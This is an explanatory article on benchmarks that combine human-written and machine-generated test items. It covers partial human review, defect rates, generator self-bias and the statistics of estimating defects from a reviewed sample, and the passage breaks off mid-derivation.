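# Partial human review of benchmarks that mix human-written and machine-generated items

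## How human-written and machine-generated items are combined

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that researchers use to measure what a model can do. The model's score is usually the share of its responses that a scoring procedure marks correct. For a long time, people wrote the test cases or took them from exams. Large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, can now write exam questions too. Many recent benchmarks combine cases from people with cases from a language model, and people have read only some of the model's cases.

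Reviewers read only part of a benchmark mainly because of the time it takes. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes machine-generated problem sets in machine learning and finance. Two domain experts inspected samples of these sets. Each problem took about 24 minutes because the expert had to solve it, compare the result with the stored answer, and go through the model's reasoning. At that pace, 3,000 problems would take about 1,200 hours.

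### The parts of an item

An *item* is one test case: the question or scenario, with whatever a scorer needs to mark the response. A very small one might read:

> Which of these numbers is prime? (A) 21 (B) 27 (C) 29 (D) 33

The *label* is the answer that the benchmark treats as correct, here C. The scorer compares responses only with the label, so if someone had entered B by mistake, a model that answered C would be marked wrong. A wrong label is one kind of *defect*, meaning a fault that makes an item's score misleading. Another is a second correct option. If the item had a fifth option, 31, which is also prime, it would have two correct options but give credit for only one. Missing information is also a defect, as when a question asks about "the numbers in the table" but the table isn't included. The *defect rate* of a group of items is the share of them that have a defect.

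An item is *machine-generated* if a language model, called the *generator*, wrote its text, label or answer options. The *reviewed sample* consists of the machine-generated items that a person checked afterwards, and the *unreviewed remainder* consists of those that no person checked individually. Items in both groups count towards the score in the same way.

### Ways of combining the two sources

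One method is to have a model write new items based on a few human-written ones, called seeds. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test AI agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. Its scenarios are meant to put an agent under pressure to do something unsafe, such as deleting files without permission. Experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each of 16 risk categories. GPT-5.4 then generated 100 candidates per category from these seeds and a written specification. A second model scored the candidates, and a selection step kept 60 per category while limiting how many could resemble one another. The result was 112 human-written scenarios and 960 machine-generated ones.

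Two annotators read 160 of the 960 scenarios, ten from each category. Jia and colleagues chose these by their position in the filtered list rather than at random. They report no individual check of the other 800, which make up about three quarters of the whole benchmark. The review was meant to validate the automated pipeline rather than to build the benchmark, and the final count includes all 960 scenarios even though some received failing marks.

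A benchmark expanded from seed questions can still receive full human review. For *CyberMaskQA* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, a model expanded a set of base questions into many variations. Another model flagged suspicious ones to speed up the review, and human validators then assessed every generated question by hand.

A model can also generate items from human-written documents. In *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote all the multiple-choice questions from UK government health guidance, and experts reviewed a random 800 of the 8,090 questions in the finished benchmark.

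Sometimes the machine writes only part of an item. MMLU is a widely used set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and by 2024 the leading models were all scoring 86% to 87% on it. To make it harder, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, dropped the easy questions, added others from a website of science problems and two existing datasets, and had GPT-4-Turbo write six more wrong options per question, for ten options in all. As in the prime-number example, a new "wrong" option may turn out to be right.

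MMLU-Pro was reviewed in two passes. Experts first verified the answers and discarded unsuitable questions, such as those that needed a missing image. Then another model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, re-evaluated all the options and flagged any that might be correct, and people examined the flagged ones. They found 1,953 correct options marked as wrong in the MMLU questions alone. They deleted such options, so the final 12,032 questions have an average of 9.47 options instead of ten. People therefore checked every answer, but they checked options marked as wrong only if Gemini flagged them, so a reviewed question can still contain unreviewed options. If GPT-4-Turbo accidentally wrote a correct option and Gemini didn't flag it, it could have stayed in.

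With *DisastQA*, people reworked machine drafts. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DisastQA*, built 2,000 multiple-choice and 1,000 open-ended questions about disaster response. A language model turned terse search queries ("flood evacuation route") into full questions, each tied to a source passage. For the multiple-choice items it also drafted one correct answer and three wrong ones. Researchers with backgrounds in disaster resilience, crisis informatics and infrastructure went through the drafts, and how much they changed depended heavily on the component:

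| Component of the item | Share of drafts that people rewrote |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 35% |
| Wrong options | 45% |
| Open-ended questions | 30% |
| Reference answers to open-ended questions | 80–100% |

The model's wording remains in 65% of the multiple-choice questions and 55% of the wrong options. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the wrong options as "human-authored". In their side-by-side examples of drafts and refined versions, an open-ended question about acid rain is thoroughly reworded, while both multiple-choice items are unchanged. Unchanged wording doesn't make an item bad, since an expert may read a draft and rightly leave it alone. Two annotators also independently validated each multiple-choice item. Experts solved 1,000 sampled items themselves and reached the labelled answer on 954, but it is unclear whether the other 46 mismatches came from solvers'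 mistakes or wrong labels.

Items from the two sources can also be kept in separate, parallel sets. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write the server side of a web application correctly and securely. Its items are graded by tests instead of an answer key. Functional tests check whether the program behaves as specified, and exploits are small scripted attacks that succeed only if the program has a security hole. People wrote the functional tests by hand and tried them out on human-reviewed solutions, and security experts developed the exploits. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, and combining each with 14 programming frameworks gives 392 tasks.

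von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, then automated the job. In their pipeline GPT-5 invents a scenario, several models write trial solutions, and GPT-5 writes and repeatedly revises the tests. It keeps an exploit only if the attack works against a vulnerable version of a program and fails against a patched one. The pipeline produced 40 new scenarios, released as AutoBaxBench. By their estimate, a scenario that took three hours to construct by hand now takes 15 minutes of human verification.

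One of the researchers audited all 71 security tests that the pipeline had generated for the 28 old scenarios and found one unsound. Four people inspected six of the 40 new scenarios, two from each level of difficulty, and no inspection is reported for the other 34. The full audit is reassuring about generated tests for human-written specifications. It is less so about AutoBaxBench, where the specifications are also machine-generated and the four inspectors called them unambiguous in only 19 of 24 ratings.

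One advantage of parallel sets is that each can expose faults in the other. The human-written and generated functional tests gave the same verdict for 80.9% of solutions to the 28 original scenarios. Von Arx and colleagues traced the worst disagreements and found two erroneous tests and two ambiguous specifications in the human-written set. One of the tests treated a duration in milliseconds as seconds, so it failed correct programs.

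### Writing, editing and checking

All of this tends to be called human validation. Jia and colleagues use the phrase for reading 160 of 960 scenarios, while *CyberMaskQA* uses it for reading every generated question. The phrase can refer to at least four different activities, which support different conclusions.

*Writing* means that a person decides the item's task and what counts as a correct response, as with the seven seeds per category in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. A second person may not have checked the item, and even items written by experts can contain errors, such as the wrong unit of time in a BaxBench test.

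In *editing*, a person changes a draft. For *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), two models drafted writing requests and 30 annotators collected the documents the requests called for. Five experts then revised ambiguous or unrealistic requests and cut irrelevant material. The 1,239 finished items have no single verifiable answer, so the experts' task was to make each request sensible and fit it to its documents. An editor has read the item but may have focused more on its wording than on its label, and the edit can introduce a new error.

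*Checking every item* means that a person judges each item against stated criteria and can reject it. Five specialists did this for *TSNBench* (2026), a test on time-sensitive networking, the engineering of networks that deliver data on a guaranteed schedule. Models had generated 1,326 multiple-choice questions from research documents. The specialists could accept, revise or reject each question, or pass it to colleagues if in doubt. They revised 185 questions and removed 387, leaving 939.

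*Checking a sample* can also lead to repairs, but only to the items in the sample. For the rest, it gives only an estimate of how many are defective. Had the *TSNBench* specialists read just a tenth of their questions, they would have discovered that many needed work, but most of the flawed questions would have gone into the benchmark unrepaired.

*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) finished with no unreviewed items. Its questions draw on the same knowledge as existing Korean benchmark questions but are meant to make that knowledge harder to apply. GPT-5.5 generated 1,964 candidates from 243 seeds. An automated audit checked each candidate against eleven criteria, and a candidate also failed as too easy if a weaker model answered it correctly. Failed candidates were revised once and tested again, which left 623.

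Annotators then read 301 of the 623 candidates, because there was not enough time or money to read them all. They passed 252 and found at least one defect in each of the other 49, about one in six, although all 49 had met the eleven automated criteria. The generator revised these 49 using the annotators' comments, and 35 passed a second reading. That made 287 finished questions, or 15% of what the generator had produced. Of the 14 candidates that failed the second reading, eight failed on a criterion they had met before the revision.

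Kim and colleagues left out the remaining 322 candidates that passed the automated stage, which nobody had read. They could have treated their 301 readings as a sample check and released a benchmark about twice the size, half of it unread, but they accepted a smaller one so that a person had approved every item. The depth of checking still varied. In the first batch, two annotators judged each candidate on all five human criteria, and two more double-checked the two criteria that mattered most to the design. In the second batch, 70 candidates had a single reader each.

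### An invented benchmark of 2,000 items

The arithmetic of partial review is easier to follow on a made-up benchmark, because real ones differ in many ways at once. Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 multiple-choice items. People wrote 400 of them, and reviewers checked all 400 and found 4 defective. A language model generated the other 1,600. Reviewers checked a random sample of 160 of these and found 8 defective.

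| | Items | Reviewed | Found defective | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 400 | 400 | 4 (1%) | 0 |
| Machine-generated | 1,600 | 160 | 8 (5%) | 1,440 |
| Whole benchmark | 2,000 | 560 | 12 | 1,440 |

The bottom row can mislead because it combines human-written and machine-generated items. The builders could truthfully say that people reviewed 28% of the benchmark, but people reviewed only 10% of the machine-generated items. The builders could also divide 12 by 560 and report that about 2% of reviewed items were defective. That is not the defect rate for either group, and it doesn't represent the whole benchmark, because human-written items make up 71% of the reviewed items but only 20% of the benchmark. Strictly speaking, the reviewed sample is the 160 machine-generated items that people checked, and the unreviewed remainder is the other 1,440. At 24 minutes an item,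 the 160 would have taken 64 hours to review, and the 1,440 would take another 576.

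## How machine-generated items differ from human-written ones

In the invented benchmark, 5% of the sampled machine-generated items were defective. In checks of real machine-generated items, defect rates have ranged from about 4% to 100%, the latter in a sample from one badly translated Icelandic set. A careful reader can find such defects in a single item, but other differences from human-written items show up only across a whole set. The questions may be too easy, differ from the ones people ask, or favour the model that wrote them.

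### Defects that a reviewer can see

CSEBenchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, is a rare example of a very large generated set that people checked in full. In *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to write questions from reference pages, textbooks and software manuals, then removed near-duplicates, leaving 11,468. People with cybersecurity expertise answered every question without seeing the source material, and a senior expert reviewed those where their answer differed from the label. The reviewers spent 672 hours, or about three and a half minutes a question, and found 1,726 faulty questions, 15% of the total.

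| Fault | Questions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Only weakly related to its topic | 397 | Removed |
| Wrong label | 384 | New label |
| More than one correct option | 298 | New wrong options from a model |
| Missing context | 261 | Context added |
| Wrong options too obvious | 216 | New wrong options from a model |
| No correct option | 149 | Correct answer added |
| Duplicate of another question | 14 | Removed |
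| Wrong type of question | 7 | Removed |

Not all of these problems make a score misleading. A question with silly wrong options is weak, but the right answer still earns credit. Wrong labels, extra correct options, missing context and missing correct options are clear defects, and together they affect 1,092 questions, or 9.5%. The 397 off-topic questions are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues report a separate score for each of 345 topics, and a question filed under the wrong topic distorts that topic's score but does little harm to the overall one. Counting these questions as defects raises the rate to 13%. The same check can therefore support a rate of 9.5%, 13% or 15%, depending on which problems are counted.

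During the repairs, a model also wrote new wrong options for 514 questions. The account of the repairs does not mention a second check of those options, although repairs can introduce new faults, as they did in KLEAR.

Most builders check far less. BenchMaker generates a benchmark from only a written description of the ability to test. Its generator, GPT-4o mini, checks its own work at each step and starts again if it finds an error. It then answers the finished question several times, and if its most common answer disagrees with the label, it compares the reasoning behind each and picks one. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) read 80 randomly chosen questions that had passed these checks. Three had a wrong label and three had no correct option, so 7.5% were defective. Another model, acting as a judge, flagged five of the 80, including only three of the six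 defective ones.

Automatic filters can still help, and *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) measured by how much. Its items are for testing models that grade AI agents. Each item is a pair of transcripts in which an agent handles the same customer-service task twice. A model writes extra instructions for the two runs, such as to be warm in one and cold in the other. The label marks the transcript with the better instruction as the better one. This label can be wrong because the agent may not follow the instruction, or may follow it too faintly for anyone to notice.

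Six people, in two panels of three, judged 150 such pairs, and the majority agreed with the label on 110 of them, or 73.3%. Two filter models had earlier screened the pairs, and each could reject a pair if it disagreed with the label. They passed 104 of the 150, and the human majority agreed with the label on 88 of those, or 84.6%. The reported confidence intervals for the two percentages overlap, but the 104 pairs are also part of the 150, so comparing the pairs that passed with those that didn't is more informative. The majority agreed with the label on 22 of the 46 rejected pairs, or 48%, against 85% of the pairs that passed.

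The filters removed 24 of the 40 labels that people disagreed with. They also removed 22 good ones, which matters little when a pair costs two or three cents to make. The second filter added almost nothing, since it rejected ten pairs that the first had passed, and eight of those had good labels. About 15% of the labels that survived both filters were still wrong according to the human majority.

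Machine translation is another way to generate items, and often a worse one. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) read samples from twelve benchmarks used for Icelandic. Three of the team, with backgrounds in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, rated each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. None of the three rated any of the 250 items sampled from the machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, as valid.

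Two of the other sets are Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Icelandic translations of ARC, a collection of American school science questions. For one version, the model was apparently also told to adapt names to Icelandic. Of the sampled items in that version, 55% were valid and 7% severely flawed, compared with 20% and 37% in the other. The adaptation also introduced some errors, such as a question that credits the process Louis Pasteur invented for milk to a "Louis Guðmundsson".

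Human checking improved the items. Two of the sets consist of questions that models wrote from Wikipedia articles. Fewer than half of the sampled items were valid in the set that nobody had verified. The set that people had verified and corrected was much better, though it still had errors. A version of the WinoGrande reasoning test that people had translated and adapted had no severely flawed items in the sample. But items described as human work can still be poor. Belebele's creators said that experts had translated it without machine help, yet its sampled items were surprisingly bad. One answer option, which should have been the country Turkey, is the Icelandic word for the bird.

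The Icelandic percentages probably overstate how many items give a misleading score. The raters knew which of the sets were machine-made, and they agreed with one another only weakly on the worst ones. Their "severely flawed" category covers both wrong answers and clumsy translation, and a model can often answer a clumsy question correctly.

### Why a rate from one pipeline does not apply to another

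The two ARC translations used the same English questions and the same model, yet the share of valid items differed almost threefold. A defect rate describes one combination of generator, instructions, subject, filters and definition of a defect, and changing any of these can change the rate substantially.

The choice of generator is the easiest factor to isolate. Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025), in *YourBench*, used 26 models in the same pipeline to write questions from documents. Three annotators judged each of about 2,000 questions on whether it was clear, sensible and answerable from its document. On average, about 85% of the questions were valid. The model o3 mini reached 96%, but its questions were among the least varied, and many were routine. A builder who picks a generator by its defect rate alone may therefore get a benchmark with few invalid questions but little variety.

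The same generator can also follow a test's guidelines better on one subject than on another. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to recreate two human-written tests of reading comprehension. CondaQA is about negation, and DROP is about quantities, such as how many more points one team scored than another. After they revised the instructions for each test over several rounds, 88.7% of the generated DROP questions followed the original guidelines, but only 72.8% of the CondaQA questions did. Listing the kinds of reasoning wanted had helped with DROP, but it sharply reduced the share of valid questions when they tried it with CondaQA.

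A rate measured on some of a pipeline's items may not apply to all of them. In the last small trial of the DROP instructions, all 16 questions were valid. The rate fell to 88.7% in the larger sample, partly because 16 is a small number and partly because Gill and colleagues had been adjusting the instructions until the trial went well. In PADMÉ, when the filters rejected a pair, the pipeline tried the same task again, up to twice, and 230 of the final 1,000 pairs came from these retries. The filters also rejected retries more often than first attempts. All 150 pairs that people judged were first attempts, so the 84.6% rate is not direct evidence about the 230 pairs from retries.

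The builders of the hypothetical 2,000-item benchmark therefore couldn't apply BenchMaker's 7.5% defect rate to their 1,440 unread items. The rate isn't very precise even for BenchMaker, because six defects in 80 items are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 15%.

### Valid items can be easier

Besides validity, Gill and colleagues examined whether the generated versions of CondaQA and DROP would test models as well as the originals do. Much of the originals' difficulty comes from small edits. A CondaQA passage might say that a fire destroyed nearly everything a man owned except a guitar and a car. An edited version adds the guitar to the things that burned. The question, whether he could use his guitar after the fire, stays the same, but the answer changes. A question and all its versions of the passage form a *bundle*, and a model gets credit only if it answers every version correctly,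 which makes it hard to do well by guessing from surface cues.

Sixteen language-technology researchers compared generated and human-written material without being told which was which. They judged the generated material valid more often in four of six categories. For example, they judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones, so anyone reviewing items one at a time would have had little reason to prefer the human-written ones.

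Gill and colleagues then tested five models on both versions. For the generated versions, they used only items that one of the researchers had judged valid, and only questions on which at least two of three human answerers agreed. The CondaQA figures below are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP figures are scores out of 100 for how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

| Model | CondaQA, original | CondaQA, generated | DROP, original | DROP, generated |
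|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, with gains of 17 to 24 points on DROP. The models' ranking on DROP stayed the same, but on CondaQA GPT-4o moved from last place to first.

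Gill and colleagues suggest that people write more inventively and stray from the guidelines in ways that make a question harder. The human-written CondaQA questions are also longer. The step-by-step instructions that made the generated items valid may also have made them simple. The generated questions went through a fresh check for ambiguity, which may explain part of the gap in scores. If the human-written originals contain more unclear questions or wrong labels, models would score lower on them for that reason alone.

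Wrong labels can also make questions look harder than they are. This happened during the development of BenchMaker, where the test models' error rate on the hardest fifth of maths questions fell from 63% to 52% after Yuan and colleagues added two steps that check labels. Further steps, which show the generator its hardest questions so far and ask for harder ones, raised the error rate to 77%, slightly above the 75% for the hardest human-written questions. YourBench's imitations of MMLU questions were also harder for models than the originals. So machine-generated items aren't always easier than human-written ones. Their difficulty depends on the pipeline, and checking that each item is valid doesn't measure it.

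### Valid items can be unlike real questions

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) studied a chatbot for students at a Warsaw university faculty and found a problem that harder questions would not have fixed. The chatbot looks up relevant pages on the faculty's site before it answers. To test this search step, they had Google's Gemini Notebook generate 1,851 questions from the site. They also asked students what they had recently needed to know and got 322 questions from 89 people.

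The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. A generated question might ask which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while a student might just write "Timetable?" The students' questions also covered fewer topics. Class schedules accounted for 27% of their questions but 8% of the generated ones, while the share of questions about internships was about four times as high in the generated set. The academic calendar answered a quarter of the student questions that a fixed page could answer.

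Only 165 of the 322 student questions had a page that answered them. The other 157 depended on live or personal information, or were too vague to match to a document. A generator that works from documents will rarely produce such questions, because it starts from what the documents can answer. The generated set therefore couldn't test whether the chatbot correctly tells users when it can't help.

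The difference had a large effect on scores. The search method that did best on the generated questions combined keyword matching with matching by meaning, and it put the right page among its top five results 89.6% of the time. On the students' 165 questions, it did so 52.7% of the time. The size of the sets doesn't explain the gap, because random draws of 165 generated questions never gave a figure below 82.4%. Returning the five most popular pages for every question would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions.

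Kucia and Gawlik also report that the ranking of search methods reversed on the students' questions, where matching by meaning alone scored 54.5% and beat the combined method by three questions out of 165. That difference is too small to say which is better, but the combined method did lose its lead of nearly five points, and it still took over a second longer per question. The students' questions also don't perfectly represent real use. People may write more tersely in a survey than to a chatbot, and many of the questions came from the same respondents.

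A reviewer could read all 1,851 generated questions and find nothing wrong with any of them, because the problem is that the set leaves out questions it should include.

### Self-bias

When CondaQA was scored by whole bundles (not shown in the table above), the three OpenAI models did better on the generated version than on the original. The other two models did worse, and Llama fell from first place to last. The generator, GPT-4-Turbo, is also an OpenAI model, so the pattern is consistent with generated items favouring their generator and closely related models. But it could be chance, since each version has only about 44 bundles, and the DROP scores show no such pattern.

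A model's advantage on items that it generated itself is called *self-bias*. It can't be read off raw scores, since a model may do well on its own questions simply because they are easy for everyone. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, deal with this in two steps. They first divide the model's accuracy on a benchmark by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same benchmark, which gives its relative accuracy. Then they compare its relative accuracy on the two kinds of benchmark:

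> self-bias = relative accuracy on the model's own benchmark − relative accuracy on a human-written benchmark

Suppose a model answers 66% of its own maths questions correctly and the reference models average 60% on them. Its relative accuracy is 66/60, or 1.10. On a human-written maths test, the model and the reference models all score 50%, so its relative accuracy is 1.00 and its self-bias is the difference, 0.10. The model's raw score is 16 points higher on its own test, mostly because that test is easier for all the models.

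Seven models generated benchmarks with the BenchMaker method and were tested on one another's. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. These figures are proportions of the reference models' average accuracy, so if those models average 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 is worth about six percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues changed one thing at a time to find the source of each model's advantage. The advantage was small when the model only reworded human-written questions (0.021 in maths). It was also small when the model chose what to ask but the wording and labels came from elsewhere (0.025), although another model, o3-mini, stood in for the human writers and labellers in that test. When the model supplied only the labels for human-written questions, its advantage was 0.092. The three figures don't add up exactly to the total, but the labels clearly matter most,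 as they did in language understanding.

In the prime-number question from the previous section, a generator that treats 27 as prime labels B as correct. When it later takes the test, it picks B again and gains a point, while a model that correctly answers 29 loses one. A wrong label of this kind therefore favors the generator, whereas BenchMaker's formula for confidence in a ranking assumes that wrong labels only add noise that affects every model equally. Finding wrong labels in review reduces this self-bias as well as the defect rate, though a reviewer can't see the bias in any one item.

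The human-written benchmark in this definition is an imperfect reference because some models seem to have been trained on its questions, which inflates their scores on it and makes them look disadvantaged on generated ones. Yuan and colleagues reduced self-bias in maths to 0.014 by having several generators correct one another's labels and reword one another's questions, then combining the results into one benchmark.

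With open-ended tasks there is no answer key, so a model often does the grading as well, and self-bias has two ways in. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated them using translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translated texts from less widely used languages, such as Bemba and Aymara, into English, under three arrangements:

- To measure bias in the test inputs, each model wrote the texts to translate, and an independent scoring program ranked the translations.
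- To measure bias in the evaluator, the texts came from an existing human-written collection, and each model ranked the translations.
- To measure both together, each model wrote the texts and also ranked the translations.

Their measure is a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. First place is 1, so a negative number means that the model's own test favours it. For example, a model that averages 1.2 on its own test and 1.5 on the others' would get −0.3. The baseline here is the other models' tests, while the Silencer definition uses a human-written benchmark, so numbers from the two studies can't be compared.

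The models showed some bias when they only wrote the texts (−0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude). When they both wrote and graded, the figures were −0.26, −0.29 and −0.55, and each model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. Bias was larger with both roles than with writing alone, but GPT-4.1's was larger still when it only graded (−0.44), so the two biases don't simply add together.

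The bias in the texts seems to come from repetitiveness. In languages they handle poorly, models reuse a few patterns of their own, and more than a fifth of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases. A model tends to translate its own repetitive texts better than the other models do. Keeping only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the bias for all three models and removed it for Claude.

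Bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English and translated from English into other languages. For a separate test with chatbot prompts, Xu and colleagues describe self-bias in English and Korean as near zero. That description fits Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was about −0.2 in both languages, almost the same as in Bemba.

### What matching rankings leave untested

Despite these differences, generated benchmarks can rank models in nearly the same order as human-written ones. The usual measure is rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 models on BenchMaker's questions and on three human-written benchmarks, and the rank correlation averaged 0.966. Shashidhar and colleagues used YourBench to write new questions in the style of seven MMLU subjects, working from a few Wikipedia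 pages for each, at a total cost of under $15. Eight models ranked in exactly the same order on the new questions as on the originals.

This is good evidence that generated items can measure much the same thing as human-written ones, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to sort strong models from weak ones. But the level of agreement isn't fixed for a given method, and neither is the defect rate. By the same measure, the correlation is −0.3 for the five models in the CondaQA comparison but 1 on DROP, with the same generator. For BenchMaker, the ordinary correlation between model scores on its benchmarks and on the human-written ones fell from 0.94–0.97 to 0.65–0.79 in the later Silencer experiments. Those experiments averaged over several generators rather than using GPT-4o mini alone, and they used 50 questions per subject area rather than 500.

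A high correlation can also hide self-bias. If the generator is one of 12 models and its own benchmark lifts it three places, pushing three others down one place each, the rank correlation is still 0.958. The benchmark then wrongly ranks the generator above those three models, and the correlation barely reflects the error.

The order of models doesn't show whether their scores are right. All five models kept their places on DROP while their scores rose by 17 points or more. A correlation with a human-written benchmark is also only as good as that benchmark. If neither set contains questions like the ones students send to a chatbot, the two can correlate perfectly without measuring how often the chatbot fails. Researchers can calculate the correlation only where a human-written benchmark already exists, and people often generate a benchmark because there isn't one.

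## What a random reviewed sample says about the unreviewed items

In the invented benchmark, reviewers read 160 of the 1,600 machine-generated items and found 8 defective, or 5%. Applying that rate to the 1,440 unread items gives an estimate of 72 more defective items. We can calculate how far off this estimate might be if the reviewers drew the 160 at random, so that every possible set of 160 was equally likely, and judged each item correctly. Real reviews often break both assumptions.

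### Drawing without replacement

A reviewer can find no defects in a random sample even when the full set contains some. Suppose two of ten items (20%) are defective, and a reviewer reads three different items chosen at random. The first is sound with probability 8/10. If it is, seven of the remaining nine are sound, so the second is sound with probability 7/9. If both are sound, the third is sound with probability 6/8. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 47% chance that the reviewer sees nothing wrong.

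The same reasoning for sets of any size gives the *hypergeometric distribution*. If a set has N items, D of them defective, and reviewers read n:

> probability of finding exactly k defects = C(D, k) × C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator is the number of samples that contain exactly k defects, and the denominator is the number of all possible samples. If 80 of the 1,600 items were defective, reviewers would find exactly 8 defects about 15% of the time, and usually between 3 and 13.

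Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend the hypergeometric distribution for checking labelled data. Many textbooks use the simpler binomial distribution, which ignores that the pool shrinks with each draw. The binomial is close enough when reviewers read less than about a tenth of the set.

Klie and colleagues also assume that errors occur independently of one another. This assumption is unnecessary if the goal is only to estimate the error rate in a fixed set of items and reviewers draw them randomly one at a time. Random selection justifies the estimate even if the generator made the same mistake in forty related items. Independence matters when reviewers draw whole clusters, such as all the questions from one document, because they may learn little more from twenty questions that share a source than from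 one.

### A range for the defect rate

Reviewers found 8 defective items in the sample and must infer D from that count. If only 2% of the 1,600 items were defective, a random sample of 160 would contain 8 or more defective items less than 2% of the time. If 10% were defective, it would contain 8 or fewer less than 2% of the time. Both rates are therefore hard to reconcile with the reviewers' count. A confidence interval gives the range of rates that are reasonably consistent with it.

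The 95% *exact* interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, contains every defect rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of finding at least the observed number of defects, and at least a 2.5% chance of finding at most that number. With binomial probabilities, 8 defects in a sample of 160 give an interval of 2.2% to 9.6%.

The *Wilson* interval replaces the exact probabilities with an approximation. It keeps every rate P that satisfies

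> (observed rate − P)² ≤ 1.96² × P(1 − P) / n

The right-hand side depends on how much a sample's rate would vary if P were the true rate. At P = 9.55%, the typical variation (the standard error) in a sample of 160 is 2.32 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 4.55 points, which is the distance from 9.55% down to the observed 5%, so 9.55% is the upper end of the interval. Samples vary less at the lower end, 2.55%, so the interval extends further above 5% than below it.

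The Wilson interval is 2.6% to 9.6%, or roughly 37 to 138 defects among the 1,440 unread items. The builders' guess of 72 could easily be too high or too low by a factor of nearly two.

The "95%" means that if many teams each drew a random sample and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Exact intervals contain it at least that often but are somewhat wider than necessary. Wilson intervals contain it closer to 95% of the time on average, but can fall a little short for some rates.

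Either method is better than the formula taught in most introductory courses, which calculates the standard error from the observed rate and extends the range equally above and below it. Here that formula gives 1.6% to 8.4%. When reviewers find no defects, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, even if they checked only five items. Klie and colleagues strongly discourage using it for low error rates, and the US standards institute NIST describes an exact method for cases with few failures.

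### The number reviewed matters more than the percentage

Builders often report that they reviewed "10% of the items". That could mean 20 items out of 200 or 809 out of 8,090. Suppose reviewers find about 5% of them defective in both cases:

| Benchmark | Reviewed | Defective | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items | 20 | 1 | 0.9% to 24% |
| 8,090 items | 809 | 40 | 3.7% to 6.7% |

The first review provides little information about the unreviewed items, while the second is quite informative. In both formulas, the width of the interval is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of items read, so halving the width requires reading about four times as many items.

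If the invented benchmark had 16,000 machine-generated items instead of 1,600, and reviewers again found 8 defects in 160, the estimated defect rate would be about as precise, even though they had read only 1% of the items. But the plausible range for the number of bad items would be much wider, at roughly 400 to 1,500.

Few dataset builders choose a sample size for its precision. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets and found 80 reported error rates, 64 of which came from checking only part of the data. The median sample was 200 items, round numbers such as 100 and 200 were popular, and none of the publications justified its sample size statistically. They recommend reading at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. At a true error rate of 5%,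 a margin of about two percentage points requires 456 items.

TACRED is a dataset for training and testing programs that identify relations between people and organizations in text. Its creators inspected 300 examples and estimated that 6.7% had errors. Another team later inspected the whole dataset and found errors in 23.9%. The gap is too large to come mainly from the small sample. Twenty errors in 300 give a Wilson interval of about 4.4% to 10%, and at a true rate of 23.9%, a random 300 would contain about 72 errors, give or take 15. The two teams must have differed in what they counted as an error or how well they spotted errors, or the 300 weren't typical. Reading 500 examples the same way would probably have produced much the same underestimate, with a narrower interval.

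### The whole batch and the unread remainder

The *finite population correction* in survey textbooks adjusts the interval in the wrong direction for the unread items in a partly reviewed benchmark. It narrows the interval when the sample is a large share of the population, but the interval for the unread items should be wider than the uncorrected one.

Let f be the fraction of the batch that reviewers read. The defect rate of the whole batch is a weighted average of the rates in the two parts:

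> batch rate = f × sample rate + (1 − f) × remainder rate

Subtracting both sides from the sample rate gives

> sample rate − batch rate = (1 − f) × (sample rate − remainder rate)

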